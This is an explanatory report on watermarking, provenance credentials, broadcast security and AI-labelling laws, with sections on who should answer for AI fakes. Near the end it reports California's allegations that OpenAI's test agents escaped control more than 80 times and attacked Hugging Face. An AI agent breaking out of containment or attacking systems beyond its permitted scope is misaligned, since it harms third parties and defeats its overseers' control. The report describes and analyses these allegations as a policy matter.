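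All of that protects only one route. A mark in the file can help on almost any route, but it needs far more people to take part. The survey that Nemecek and colleagues cite found adequate watermarking in 38% of AI image generators and support for C2PA-style labels in only 18%. These figures understate coverage, because the largest services mark their output and produce a large share of the pictures. Each new participant helps against careless users roughly in proportion to its share of the output. But going from 38% to 90% achieves very little against someone looking for an unmarked generator, because they need to find only one.

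How much channel security can achieve therefore depends on how much harm arrives through hijacked or stolen channels, which nobody appears to have measured. The closest thing to a census dates from 2019, when the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as non-consensual pornography, which people can spread without hijacking a channel. At most three known hijacks used AI content. Even if some hijacks went unnoticed, ordinary accounts and websites almost certainly carry the great majority of harmful fakes by number.

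A fake on a trusted channel may do far more harm than one from a stranger. Suppose that one harmful fake in 1,000 arrives through a hijacked channel and does 100 times as much harm as each of the others. Perfect channel security would then prevent 100/1,099, or about 9%, of the total harm. If that fake did 1,000 times as much harm, the figure would be about 50%. Both ratios are guesses. A ratio of 1,000 would need something like a believed evacuation order in a large city, which has not happened. Most recorded hijacks caused offence and confusion.

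### Which layer should come first?

Channel security is the best use of a station's next ten hours of work. The faults are known, the repairs are cheap, and they protect listeners who have never heard of a watermark. They also stop hijackers who use no AI, as most don't. But securing channels has almost no effect on social media, and it doesn't prevent a state broadcaster from lying to its own audience.

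The main argument for watermarks is scale. A handful of companies can mark billions of files without photographers, publishers or viewers having to do anything, and the mark often survives uploads that destroy a credential. But the detector can identify only files from companies that take part, and outsiders can't measure its errors.

Supporters of Content Credentials can answer that it is better to sign real pictures than to look for fakes. There will always be another generator, but photographers who want to be believed have every reason to sign their pictures, and signing doesn't require winning an arms race. This is probably the best of the long-run arguments. It is also the furthest from being true in practice, because hardly any published photographs carry credentials and the approach depends on viewers noticing a label.

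Signed live video combines both kinds of defence, but it can't come first while nobody is known to use it outside trials.

A radio engineer, a camera maker and an AI company do different work with different money, so they don't have to agree on which defence comes first. The choice matters more to a legislator or a platform, whose attention is limited. Both would benefit from having the missing measurement described above before making any large commitment.

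### Genuine pictures without marks

Any scheme that marks genuine media risks casting suspicion on the genuine media it leaves out. Susser and colleagues point out that anyone can delete a credential, so a checker who wanted to deter deletion would have to treat a missing one as grounds for suspicion. That is fair only if nearly all genuine media carries a credential.

Suppose people post 10,000 pictures of the flood, 100 of them fake, and no fake carries a credential. If 60% of the genuine pictures are signed, 3,960 are not, so a viewer who dismisses everything unsigned will reject about 40 real pictures for each fake. Even if 99% of the genuine pictures are signed, 99 real pictures and 100 fakes are unsigned, so an unsigned picture is about equally likely to be real or fake.

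Automatic detectors are a weak fallback for unsigned media. In results that Jia and colleagues collected, one detector was right 89.6% of the time overall but 64.3% of the time on re-digitised pictures, such as photographs of a screen.

Unsigned pictures would come disproportionately from owners of older phones, witnesses who strip a file's metadata for their own safety, and people whose evidence had passed through a messaging app. Much of the deepfake-related misinformation that Twomey and colleagues found on Twitter during the war in Ukraine already came from people calling real footage fake, and a rule against unsigned media would give them a respectable reason to do so. In Minnesota, the White House could have put a valid signature on its altered photograph, while the rule would have treated Levy Armstrong's video of her own arrest as suspect, since it was presumably unsigned like nearly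 all such footage.

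## What does the law require of developers, platforms and broadcasters?

Lawmakers have ordered some of the companies that make or distribute media to attach marks to it, and others to read those marks, keep them or show them to viewers. No legislature has told the public to distrust unsigned media. Most of these duties are new. China's took effect in September 2025, India's in February 2026 and California's first ones in August 2026. The European Union's duty to mark AI output did not apply to generators already on the market until 2 December 2026.

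### Developers in the European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that it is artificial. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible and allowing for cost. Tools that only help with standard editing, or that do not substantially change the user's material, are exempt. The provider of a program that raises the water level in the flood clip must therefore ensure the result is marked, but the provider of one that only sharpens the picture need not.

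Every provider was originally due to comply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the AI Act in July, gave systems already on the market before that date until 2 December, but newer ones had to comply immediately, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that nobody has to mark material that was in circulation before 2 August, although the European Commission recommends doing so where feasible.

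Article 50(2) does not mention C2PA or watermarks. One of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, lists watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proof of provenance, logs and fingerprints as possible techniques. The Commission published a more detailed code of practice on 10 June 2026. Independent experts drew it up (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Its first draft, from December 2025, called for signed metadata together with an invisible watermark, on the grounds that no single technique was enough.

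The code is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). A developer that ignores it will therefore probably have to explain why its own method is as good.

The *AI Act Update* from FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

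According to the Omnibus's recitals, the European Commission's AI Office enforces the rule for systems embedded in the largest platforms and for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group. National authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office therefore supervises Google's image generator, while a national authority usually supervises a start-up that builds on another company's model. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a case, the office has four months to say whether it will.

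The Omnibus also requires developers to prevent some content, and marking that content is no defence. Since 2 December, nobody may market an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the operative text, which applies the ban to systems intended for that purpose. The ban also covers systems where such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against it.

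### Developers in California

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) dates from 2024, and the legislature has amended it three times since October 2025. AB 853 postponed the Act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms, camera makers and sites that host AI models. On 30 September 2026 the governor approved SB 1000, which rewrote the developers' duties with immediate effect, and AB 2713, which rewrote the platforms' duties.

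The original law covered only generators with more than a million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 removed that threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains, so the law now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system available to the public in California. SB 1000 also narrowed the exemption for entertainment services without user-generated material, which used to include streaming, film and television and now applies only to video games.

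The text of SB 1000, published by CalMatters (2026), requires a developer to put a hidden disclosure in any image, video or audio that its system creates or alters. Cropping, resizing, colour changes and other minor edits don't count. The disclosure must give:

- the developer's name
- the system's name and version
- the date and time
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created the content or altered it

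It must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with" and must work with widely recognised industry standards. These requirements apply only as far as is technically feasible and, unlike the European rule, they do not cover text.

California's law doesn't name C2PA or watermarks either, but a developer would struggle to comply using only one of them, because a Content Credential is too easy to delete and a watermark has little room for all five items. The law lets the disclosure link to a permanent web page instead of containing the details, so a developer could combine the two by having the watermark carry only a record number.

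Developers must also provide a free public tool that checks whether their system made or altered a file, or send users to a suitable tool run by someone else. People must be able to use it without visiting the developer's website, for example through a programming interface. Google's ban on automated bulk checking could conflict with this requirement, although the law lets developers impose reasonable limits to prevent misuse.

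SB 1000 dropped an original requirement that developers give users the option of a visible label. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) records the dispute. The bill's author argued that visible labels imply that everything unlabelled is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy replied that they are the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from. The change makes little difference to deception, because a person passing off an AI-generated flood as real would never have chosen the label. It matters more for honest users, who now depend on platforms to make the hidden disclosure visible.

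The committee's analysis also warns that ordinary screenshot and compression tools strip watermarks fairly easily. That is too pessimistic about current systems, as tests by Nemecek and colleagues showed. But the analysis also describes a forgery that takes no technical skill, in which someone asks an AI generator to return a real photograph unchanged and it comes back with an AI mark. The new "created or altered" item might help here, if the generator records the difference correctly.

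Disability Rights California raised another problem with the bill. People with conditions such as ALS may speak through AI voice tools, and a mark on their speech would wrongly class it as synthetic and could reveal their disability. The bill therefore exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029. A developer that falsely claims the exemption faces a $50,000 penalty per violation, ten times the usual amount.

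### Copies that other people run

A developer that licenses its system must tell the licensee about the law. If the developer learns that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to restore compliance or stop using the system, and must report which it did. If the licensee does neither, the developer must tell the state's Attorney General. Developers don't have to look for violations, and they can rarely identify the people who have downloaded an open model.

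AB 853 is meant to fill this gap by regulating the sites where people download models. From 1 January 2027, these sites may not knowingly offer a generative AI system that doesn't place the required disclosures, according to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024). Because SB 1000 removed the user threshold, this rule appears to cover small models as well as popular ones. A site with thousands of unmarked image generators could have to remove many of them, though the rule applies only to those it knowingly offers.

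Cameras and phones first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028 must by default mark what they capture with a hidden record of the manufacturer, the device and the time, as far as that is feasible and compatible with widely adopted specifications. A mode that the owner has to switch on, like Apple's in 2026, would probably not comply.

The ordinary penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that broke the rules for a year would owe about $1.8 million, a small sum for a large AI company. Only the Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms that individuals cannot. SB 1000 ended any suit filed before 30 September over conduct that the new version allows, such as failing to offer the visible label in August.

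### China's own format

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. Services that generate synthetic content must add a hidden label to the file's metadata and, where the content could mislead people, a visible or audible label as well. The hidden label identifies the content as synthetic and gives the service's name or code and a content number. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

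The Chinese standard defines its own metadata field instead of using C2PA. An image can therefore comply with Chinese law while a C2PA validator reports "No Content Credentials found". A platform that operates worldwide has to read both formats.

At a user's request, a service may provide a copy without the visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the service keeps a record for at least six months. The measures also bind ordinary people more directly than European or Californian law does. Anyone who posts synthetic content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously delete, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so. The measures set no fines of their own and leave punishment to existing laws.

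### Publishers and other users of AI tools

Article 50(4) of the AI Act applies to "deployers", the people and organisations that use an AI system other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Deployers who use AI to make or alter images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic must disclose this by the time the audience first sees or hears the content. They must also disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated.

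Under the second duty, a newspaper doesn't have to disclose AI text if the text has been through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Article limits this exception to text, although Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary 'Code of Practice'* (2026) describes it as if it also covered deepfakes. A broadcaster that airs a realistic AI reconstruction of the flood must therefore tell viewers, however carefully its editors checked the pictures. For obviously artistic, satirical or fictional works, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough.

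The Article covers only professional use, so much of the material that spreads on social media falls outside it. A European ministry that posted a picture like the White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong would have had to disclose the alteration, but a private citizen who posted a deepfake of a flood for fun would not.

California's Act puts no disclosure duty on publishers or individuals. A separate law, AB 2355, requires disclosure when campaign advertisements contain AI-altered material. In 2024 the FCC proposed requiring broadcasters to announce AI-generated content in political advertisements, but it has not adopted the rule. Federal law forbids stations to censor advertisements by legally qualified candidates, so a station may have to air one that contains a deepfake, but it is not liable for what the candidate says. American broadcasters' main duty in this area is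 still to secure their equipment, as the FCC has ordered.

### Platforms that must keep the record

A California law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 covers social media, file-sharing, mass-messaging and search services with more than two million monthly users. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which requires these services to detect provenance data, show users whether it identifies a file as AI-generated or captured by a camera, and let users inspect the details. As far as technically feasible, they must not knowingly strip that data or a digital signature from files.

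LinkedIn and the platforms that failed The Washington Post's upload test would have to change their practice, unless they could show that keeping credentials was infeasible. Recompression makes the old manifest invalid, so to preserve a usable record a platform would have to sign a new one, as an editing application does.

The duty covers only data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards-setting body. C2PA's credentials almost certainly qualify, and IPTC's plain tag probably does. SynthID probably doesn't, because it is a company's private system, so a platform could ignore it even though it is the mark most likely to survive an upload.

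AB 2713 also fixed a weakness in AB 853, which would have let a platform meet the inspection duty by offering a download of the file with its provenance data attached. A platform that offers such downloads must now supply the data in a form that people can't easily attach to unrelated content. Otherwise a forger might try to move the record from a genuine flood photograph to a fake.

China's platforms already have to check the metadata of uploads, and they grade their labels by the strength of the evidence. If the hidden label is present, the platform tells viewers that the content is synthetic. If the only evidence is the uploader's declaration, it tells them that the content may be synthetic. If the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected synthetic. This conveys uncertainty better than a single label, but there is no category for photographs signed by a camera.

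India's amended internet rules took effect on 20 February 2026. Services that let people make synthetic media must label it prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. The largest social media services must ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the post if it is. The government dropped a draft requirement that the label cover at least 10% of the picture. Platforms must also obey a court or government takedown order within three hours, down from 36. The rules don't mention C2PA. A platform that breaks the rules risks losing its legal immunity for what users post, which could cost it far more than a fixed fine.

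The EU's AI Act has no direct equivalent for platforms. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, and lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way to reduce them.

### What American platforms are immune from

India can threaten to remove immunity because its law makes immunity conditional. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is much harder for a state to get around. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. If a user's fake flood video causes a panic, the people harmed generally can't sue the platform that spread it. The immunity doesn't extend to federal crimes or to material the service helped create. Courts have not settled whether it protects an AI developer whose model generated the offending material, and the law's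 two main sponsors have said it should not.

California tested these limits with two election laws. In July 2024 Elon Musk shared a parody video in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her a "diversity hire". Two months later the state passed AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content in the months before a vote, and AB 2839, which prohibited people from distributing certain deceptively altered election material. Christopher Kohls, who had made the video, sued, and X separately challenged AB 2655.

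In August 2025 Judge John Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrode AB 2655, which would have made platforms responsible for their users' fakes. He also ruled that AB 2839, which banned the fakes themselves, was so broad that it violated the constitutional right to free speech. Both laws were still blocked in June 2026, according to the committee's analysis.

AB 2713 only requires a platform to pass on information that a camera or AI developer attached, whereas AB 2655 required it to judge whether a video was deceptive. American courts are more willing to accept rules that make businesses disclose plain facts. But platforms could argue that the state is dictating how they present other people's speech, and no court is known to have ruled on the question.

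Congress can create exceptions that a state cannot. Since May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request.

### A president's voice on the phone

Before any of these marking rules took effect, US authorities had to deal with phone calls that used a cloned voice. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. It told them to "save" their vote for the general election in November, although people who vote in a primary can also vote in the general election. The caller ID showed the number of a former state Democratic chair.

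Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, he admitted writing the script, hiring an acquaintance to clone the voice, choosing the number to display, and directing another company to send the calls to Lingo Telecom. The acquaintance, a magician named Paul Carpenter, told NBC News that Kramer had paid him $150 and that the recording took less than 20 minutes to make.

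In February 2024 the FCC confirmed that existing limits on robocalls with artificial voices also apply to AI voices. In May it proposed a $6 million fine for Kramer, its first involving generative AI, according to Fortune (2024). Kramer had not placed the calls himself, but the FCC also holds responsible anyone so involved in the calls that they effectively initiated them. It imposed the fine in September.

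The FCC (2024) fined Kramer for the false caller ID, not for the cloned voice, so he would have broken the same rule if he had hired a human impressionist.

New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer on 11 felony charges of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 charges of impersonating a candidate, each carrying up to a year in jail. The defence argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary. NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports that the jury acquitted him in June 2025. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay the FCC's fine, according to CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. The FCC can't collect such a fine itself and depends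 on the Justice Department to sue for it.

The FCC first sought $2 million from the phone company Lingo, which had given the calls an A rating. Lingo settled for $1 million in August 2024 (WBUR, 2024) and agreed to check its callers more strictly. The League of Women Voters and other plaintiffs also sued Kramer, Lingo and two other companies involved in the calls. All three companies settled, and a court order then ended the case.

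Pindrop, a company that detects fake voices, analysed the recording and concluded that someone had made it with ElevenLabs' voice-cloning software. Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs then suspended the account responsible. No regulator is known to have penalised ElevenLabs, and in January 2024 no American law required it to mark its output.

The penalty that a regulator clearly secured therefore came from the phone company. Lingo was easy to identify, depended on the FCC's rules for its business, and had signed a record of what it had asserted about each call. Kramer was also easy to identify, since he admitted what he had done, but the criminal case against him depended on whether old election offences covered the call.

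A marking law like California's would not have changed what voters heard when they answered the call. The state's current rules require voice tools available to the public there to put a hidden disclosure in their audio as far as possible. Such a disclosure might have let investigators do without Pindrop's analysis.

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Layer | Who owes the duty | Duty | Enforcement so far |
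|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers, EU | Providers of generative systems | Machine-readable marks, since 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December for older ones | No known fines |
| AI developers, California | Producers of publicly accessible generative systems | Hidden disclosure and a free checking tool, since 2 August 2026 | No known cases |
| AI services, China | Services that generate synthetic content | Visible and metadata labels, since 1 September 2025 | Regulators have announced action against unlabelled content |
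| Model-hosting sites, California | Sites that offer models for download | Not knowingly offering systems that lack disclosures | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Cameras and phones, California | Device makers | Hidden record of origin by default on new devices | Starts 1 January 2028 |
| Publishing, EU | Professional users of AI | Disclosing deepfakes and some AI text, since 2 August 2026 | No known fines |
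| Platforms, California | Services with over two million monthly users | Reading, showing and keeping provenance data | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Platforms, China | Services that distribute content | Checking metadata and labelling, since 1 September 2025 | As for AI services |
| Platforms, India | The largest social media services | Asking uploaders, checking and labelling, since 20 February 2026 | No known loss of immunity |
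| Broadcasting, US | Stations, cable and satellite operators | Securing equipment, since 29 September 2026 | No known penalties under the new rules |
| Phone networks, US | Phone companies | Signing and checking callers' numbers | Lingo settled for $1 million |
| Phone calls, US | Callers | No deceptive caller ID, and consent for most AI-voiced robocalls | $6 million fine for Kramer, who says he won't pay |

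## Which layer can AI developers fairly be held responsible for?

After the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, regulators penalised a phone company, but they are not known to have penalised the maker of the software that apparently cloned the voice. This outcome may have been lawful but unfair.

AI developers can fairly be held responsible for the systems they run. That covers the marks on their services' output, the requests those services accept, any feed where they show the results, and the AI agents they test. The case is much weaker for break-ins at badly secured stations and for what strangers do with a downloaded model.

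### Four tests

Four questions capture most of what makes a demand on a developer fair:

- Control: could the developer have changed this step by altering its own software, accounts or contracts?
- Foresight: would a competent developer have expected this kind of harm, even if it couldn't predict the victim?
- Causal contribution: how much less likely or less serious would the harm have been without the developer's product?
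- Cheapest prevention: could anyone else have prevented the harm for less?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar and judge Guido Calabresi argued that the law should put the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, a party now known as the cheapest cost avoider. Courts are bad at working out everybody's costs, so in 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed an easier test, which asks who is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it and then act on the answer. This test suits AI because only the developer knows how often its detector is wrong or how many of its users ask for deepfakes of politicians.

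The tests can give different answers. Control, foresight and causal contribution mostly determine who deserves blame for a past harm, while Calabresi's test identifies who should prevent the next one, and that may be someone who did nothing wrong. Control is also a precondition, because a company can't fairly be required to do something it has no power to do.

| What the developer might have to do | Control | Foresight | Causal contribution | Cheapest to prevent? |
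|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark its output | Full on its own service | Strong | Weak | Yes |
| Refuse impersonation and close abusive accounts | Full on its own service | Strong | Strong | Yes, in clear cases |
| Offer a public detector | Full | Strong | Weak | Yes |
| Police a feed it runs | Full | Strong | Strong | Yes |
| Stop customers using its models to break into channels | Partial | Strong by late 2026 | Weak so far | Rarely |
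| Contain its own agents during tests | Full | Strong | Strong | Yes |

### Marking output

Susser and colleagues describe watermarking as a collaboration in which the company running a model adds a signal for detectors to find. Without that signal, a detector has to look for flaws that developers are working to remove. Susser and colleagues also distinguish the company that builds a model from the company that provides it to the public. Microsoft, for example, sells products that use OpenAI's models. The duty to mark should fall on the provider, because the provider decides whether the marking software runs.

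Marking easily passes the cost test. Suppose it costs a hundredth of a cent per image, or $100,000 for a billion images. If a journalist needs half an hour to investigate a suspicious picture, at $40 an hour, the same money pays for 5,000 investigations. Marking therefore pays for itself if it saves one investigation for every 200,000 images marked. Both costs are guesses, but the conclusion holds unless marking is far more expensive than this.

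The causal link between a missing mark and the harm is weaker. An unmarked fake of the flooded high street deceives people because somebody posted it as real, and the missing mark only removes one chance of catching it. That justifies penalising the developer for failing to mark the fake, but hardly making the developer pay for the damage the panic caused.

### Refusing requests and closing accounts

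A developer sees the request, the account, and any photograph or voice sample the user uploads. It can't see the caption the user adds later, and it often can't tell whether the person in the picture agreed. It can fairly be expected to refuse requests to undress a woman in a photograph, or to clone a president's voice without proof of permission. Satire is harder to judge, as the Kamala Harris parody that Elon Musk shared in 2024 showed.

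Voice-cloning companies have good reason to expect this kind of abuse. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried to clone politicians' voices with six popular tools and got convincing false statements in 193 of 240 attempts. ElevenLabs blocked cloning of American and British politicians but not other European ones, so it had already built a safeguard that would have taken little effort to extend to more names.

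Strict filters also block honest requests. Suppose users make a million requests involving public figures and 1% of them are meant to deceive. A filter that catches 90% of the deceptive requests and wrongly refuses 5% of the others will block 9,000 deceptive requests and 49,500 honest ones. Developers would wrongly refuse fewer requests if they asked for proof of consent in doubtful cases, or if they relied more on closing accounts after misuse, when they can judge what the user did with the result.

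To close the right account, a developer has to trace a file to the person who made it. Susser and colleagues note that a watermark could carry a user's identity as well as the model's, at least in images and video, and warn that anyone with access could then use it for surveillance. A government trying to find out who made an embarrassing satire would ask for the same records. It is reasonable to expect developers to keep enough information to act on serious abuse, but not to write every user's identity into every file.

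### Offering a detector

Only the company that holds the secret behind a watermark can let the public check for the watermark, or authorise someone else to do so. Because the company has complete control over detection and can provide it most easily, a duty to offer a detector is easy to defend, even though the lack of one doesn't cause anyone to be deceived.

Requiring developers to hand over the detector itself would be unfair. Susser and colleagues point out that most AI watermarks use the same key for writing and reading, so anyone who holds the detector can forge the mark. A detection website with a daily limit, like Google's, is a reasonable compromise.

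A developer that keeps its detector secret should publish the detector's error rates and investigate when a photographer disputes a result. Calabresi and Hirschoff ask who is best placed to weigh the costs of accidents against the costs of avoiding them. Their question leads to the same conclusion, because only the company that chose the detection threshold can compare the harm from false alarms with the harm from misses.

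### Making the picture and showing it

A company that only makes a generator can say that it doesn't know where a picture will go, and a platform can say that it didn't make the picture, but a company that makes a generator and runs a platform can't use either excuse.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, bought the social network X in March 2025. From late December that year, users replied to photographs of women on X by asking Grok to put them in bikinis or less, and Grok's account posted the results in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which X had earlier sued, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about three million sexualised pictures in 11 days. It estimated that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children, a figure that rests on roughly 100 images in the sample.

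X's safety team put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Those users were at fault, but xAI controlled the model, the account that posted the pictures and the site that displayed them. In January 2026 the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then said that Grok would stop editing real people into revealing clothes. Since it made these changes within days, it could presumably have made them before the pictures spread.

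Regulators acted against both X and xAI. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Two weeks later, the European Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. The investigations were not findings of guilt, but the regulators' actions show whom they considered able to fix the problem. Ofcom's powers also depended on distribution. It said it couldn't investigate the making of illegal images on the standalone Grok service in the same way, because of how British law applied to chatbots.

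Marking these pictures would not have helped the women in them, since everyone could see that the pictures came from Grok. The women were humiliated, and the way to prevent that was for Grok to refuse to make the pictures.

OpenAI's Sora app, which opened in September 2025, showed a feed of videos its users had generated and let people decide who could use their likeness. Viewers inside the app knew that everything was synthetic, so labels mattered mainly when somebody downloaded a clip and posted it elsewhere. OpenAI put a moving visible mark on downloads and attached a Content Credential. Within days, other companies offered tools to remove the visible mark. The platforms that The Washington Post tested discarded the credential.

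OpenAI could fairly be held responsible for what it showed in the feed and for the marks on clips that left the feed. The platforms that discarded the credentials are responsible for doing so. The app is no longer a current example, because OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing the app.

### When customers use AI to break in

Officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, writes that attackers were combining software meant for testing a client's defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an AI agent, given very simple instructions,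 found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

AI developers can no longer claim to be surprised by the use of AI in hacking. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in June the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that advanced AI could transform hacking within months. In September, attacks still had not risen in line with the record rate at which software makers were issuing fixes. By November, the alliance's officials were describing such a rise.

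AI developers have only partial control over how their models are used. A company can cut off a reseller it catches misusing its service, but it can do nothing about a model running on an attacker's own computer. Loui said that the safeguards on the older open models attackers used were easy to overcome.

The contribution of AI tools to attacks also looks modest so far. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC as saying that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. They did add speed, persistence and low cost. The agency also said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, and the NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

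A station that still uses a factory password can therefore prevent its own hijacking more easily than anyone else can. It would need to change the password even if every AI company policed its customers perfectly, because intruders can hijack a station without AI, as they did in 2016 when they put a furry podcast on the air.

To see how the two efforts interact, suppose each of the 25,800 American operators that relay emergency alerts has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of airing a false alert that does $200 million of harm. This is pessimistic, because it implies one such disaster about every four years and none has happened yet. The expected annual harm is $2,000 per operator, or $51.6 million in all.

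| Who acts | Harm prevented per year |
|---|---|
| Stations secure their equipment, stopping 90% of attacks | $46.4 million |
| Developers police their services, stopping 25% of attacks | $12.9 million |
| Developers stop 25% of what remains after the stations have acted | $1.3 million |

The FCC estimates that the stations' work costs about $26 million a year, so it is worth doing first. Policing by developers is worth much less after that, though it would also protect hospitals, banks and everyone else the developers' customers might attack. The figure in the last row could be too low, because intruders who can get past a good password may rely on AI more than other intruders do. If all of them used commercial services, developers could in principle prevent the whole remaining $5.2 million.

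The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, from December 2026, warns that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for every organisation. If those models can find flaws that no station could reasonably have fixed in time, the station is no longer the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, and the developer's duty grows.

### When the developer's own agents break in

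California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, is about the company's own tests, not its customers. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that in July hundreds of experimental AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has not ruled on these allegations. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the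 break-in a "warning shot".

California is suing OpenAI under two laws. One bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and the state says OpenAI's safety assurances were misleading. The other covers public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as a road or a river. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports the nuisance claim.

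Product makers have beaten public nuisance claims by arguing that they had no control. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because a manufacturer doesn't usually control its product after selling it. That argument would help an AI developer whose customer had hijacked a radio station. It would help OpenAI much less here, because no customer was involved and the agents were part of its own research.

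If the allegations are true, OpenAI fails all four tests, because it ran the environment, it had warned for years about AI-powered attacks, its agents did the damage, and securing one testing environment costs far less than protecting every computer on the internet from it. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* quotes a similar argument, that the effects of weak safeguards can reach far beyond the company responsible.

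None of the known station hijacks happened this way. A ruling against OpenAI would make developers responsible for containing their tests, but it would do little to clarify what they owe a broadcaster attacked by someone who bought a subscription.

### "They will only use another model"

The most common objection to duties on developers is that a determined forger will go elsewhere. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman considered the same problem in a 1986 article on requiring "gatekeepers", such as accountants and lawyers, to police their clients. He argued that this works only if gatekeepers can reliably stop wrongdoers, whatever alternatives the market offers. AI developers don't meet that condition, because a forger who is refused can download a model that neither refuses requests nor marks its output.

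Susser and colleagues reply that marks don't have to be perfect to be useful, because they add friction. A skilled attacker can remove one mark but would find it much harder to remove millions. The benefit depends on how many people switch to another tool when a service refuses them. If 70% of those who want a deceptive clip start with a large commercial service and half of them give up when it refuses, that prevents 35% of the clips. The people who give up are probably the least committed, so the harm prevented would be less than 35%. Nobody has published a good measurement of either share.

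A developer of open models can raise the same objection, that its model made no difference because others were available. Suppose either of two free models could have produced the fake flood clip. If one were removed, the forger would use the other, so neither developer made a difference on its own. But the forger needed one of them, so it would be odd to conclude that nobody contributed. One solution is to average over the orders in which the models might have appeared. In each order, the first model made the clip possible and the second added nothing, so each developer gets half the responsibility. With ten equivalent models, each would get a tenth.

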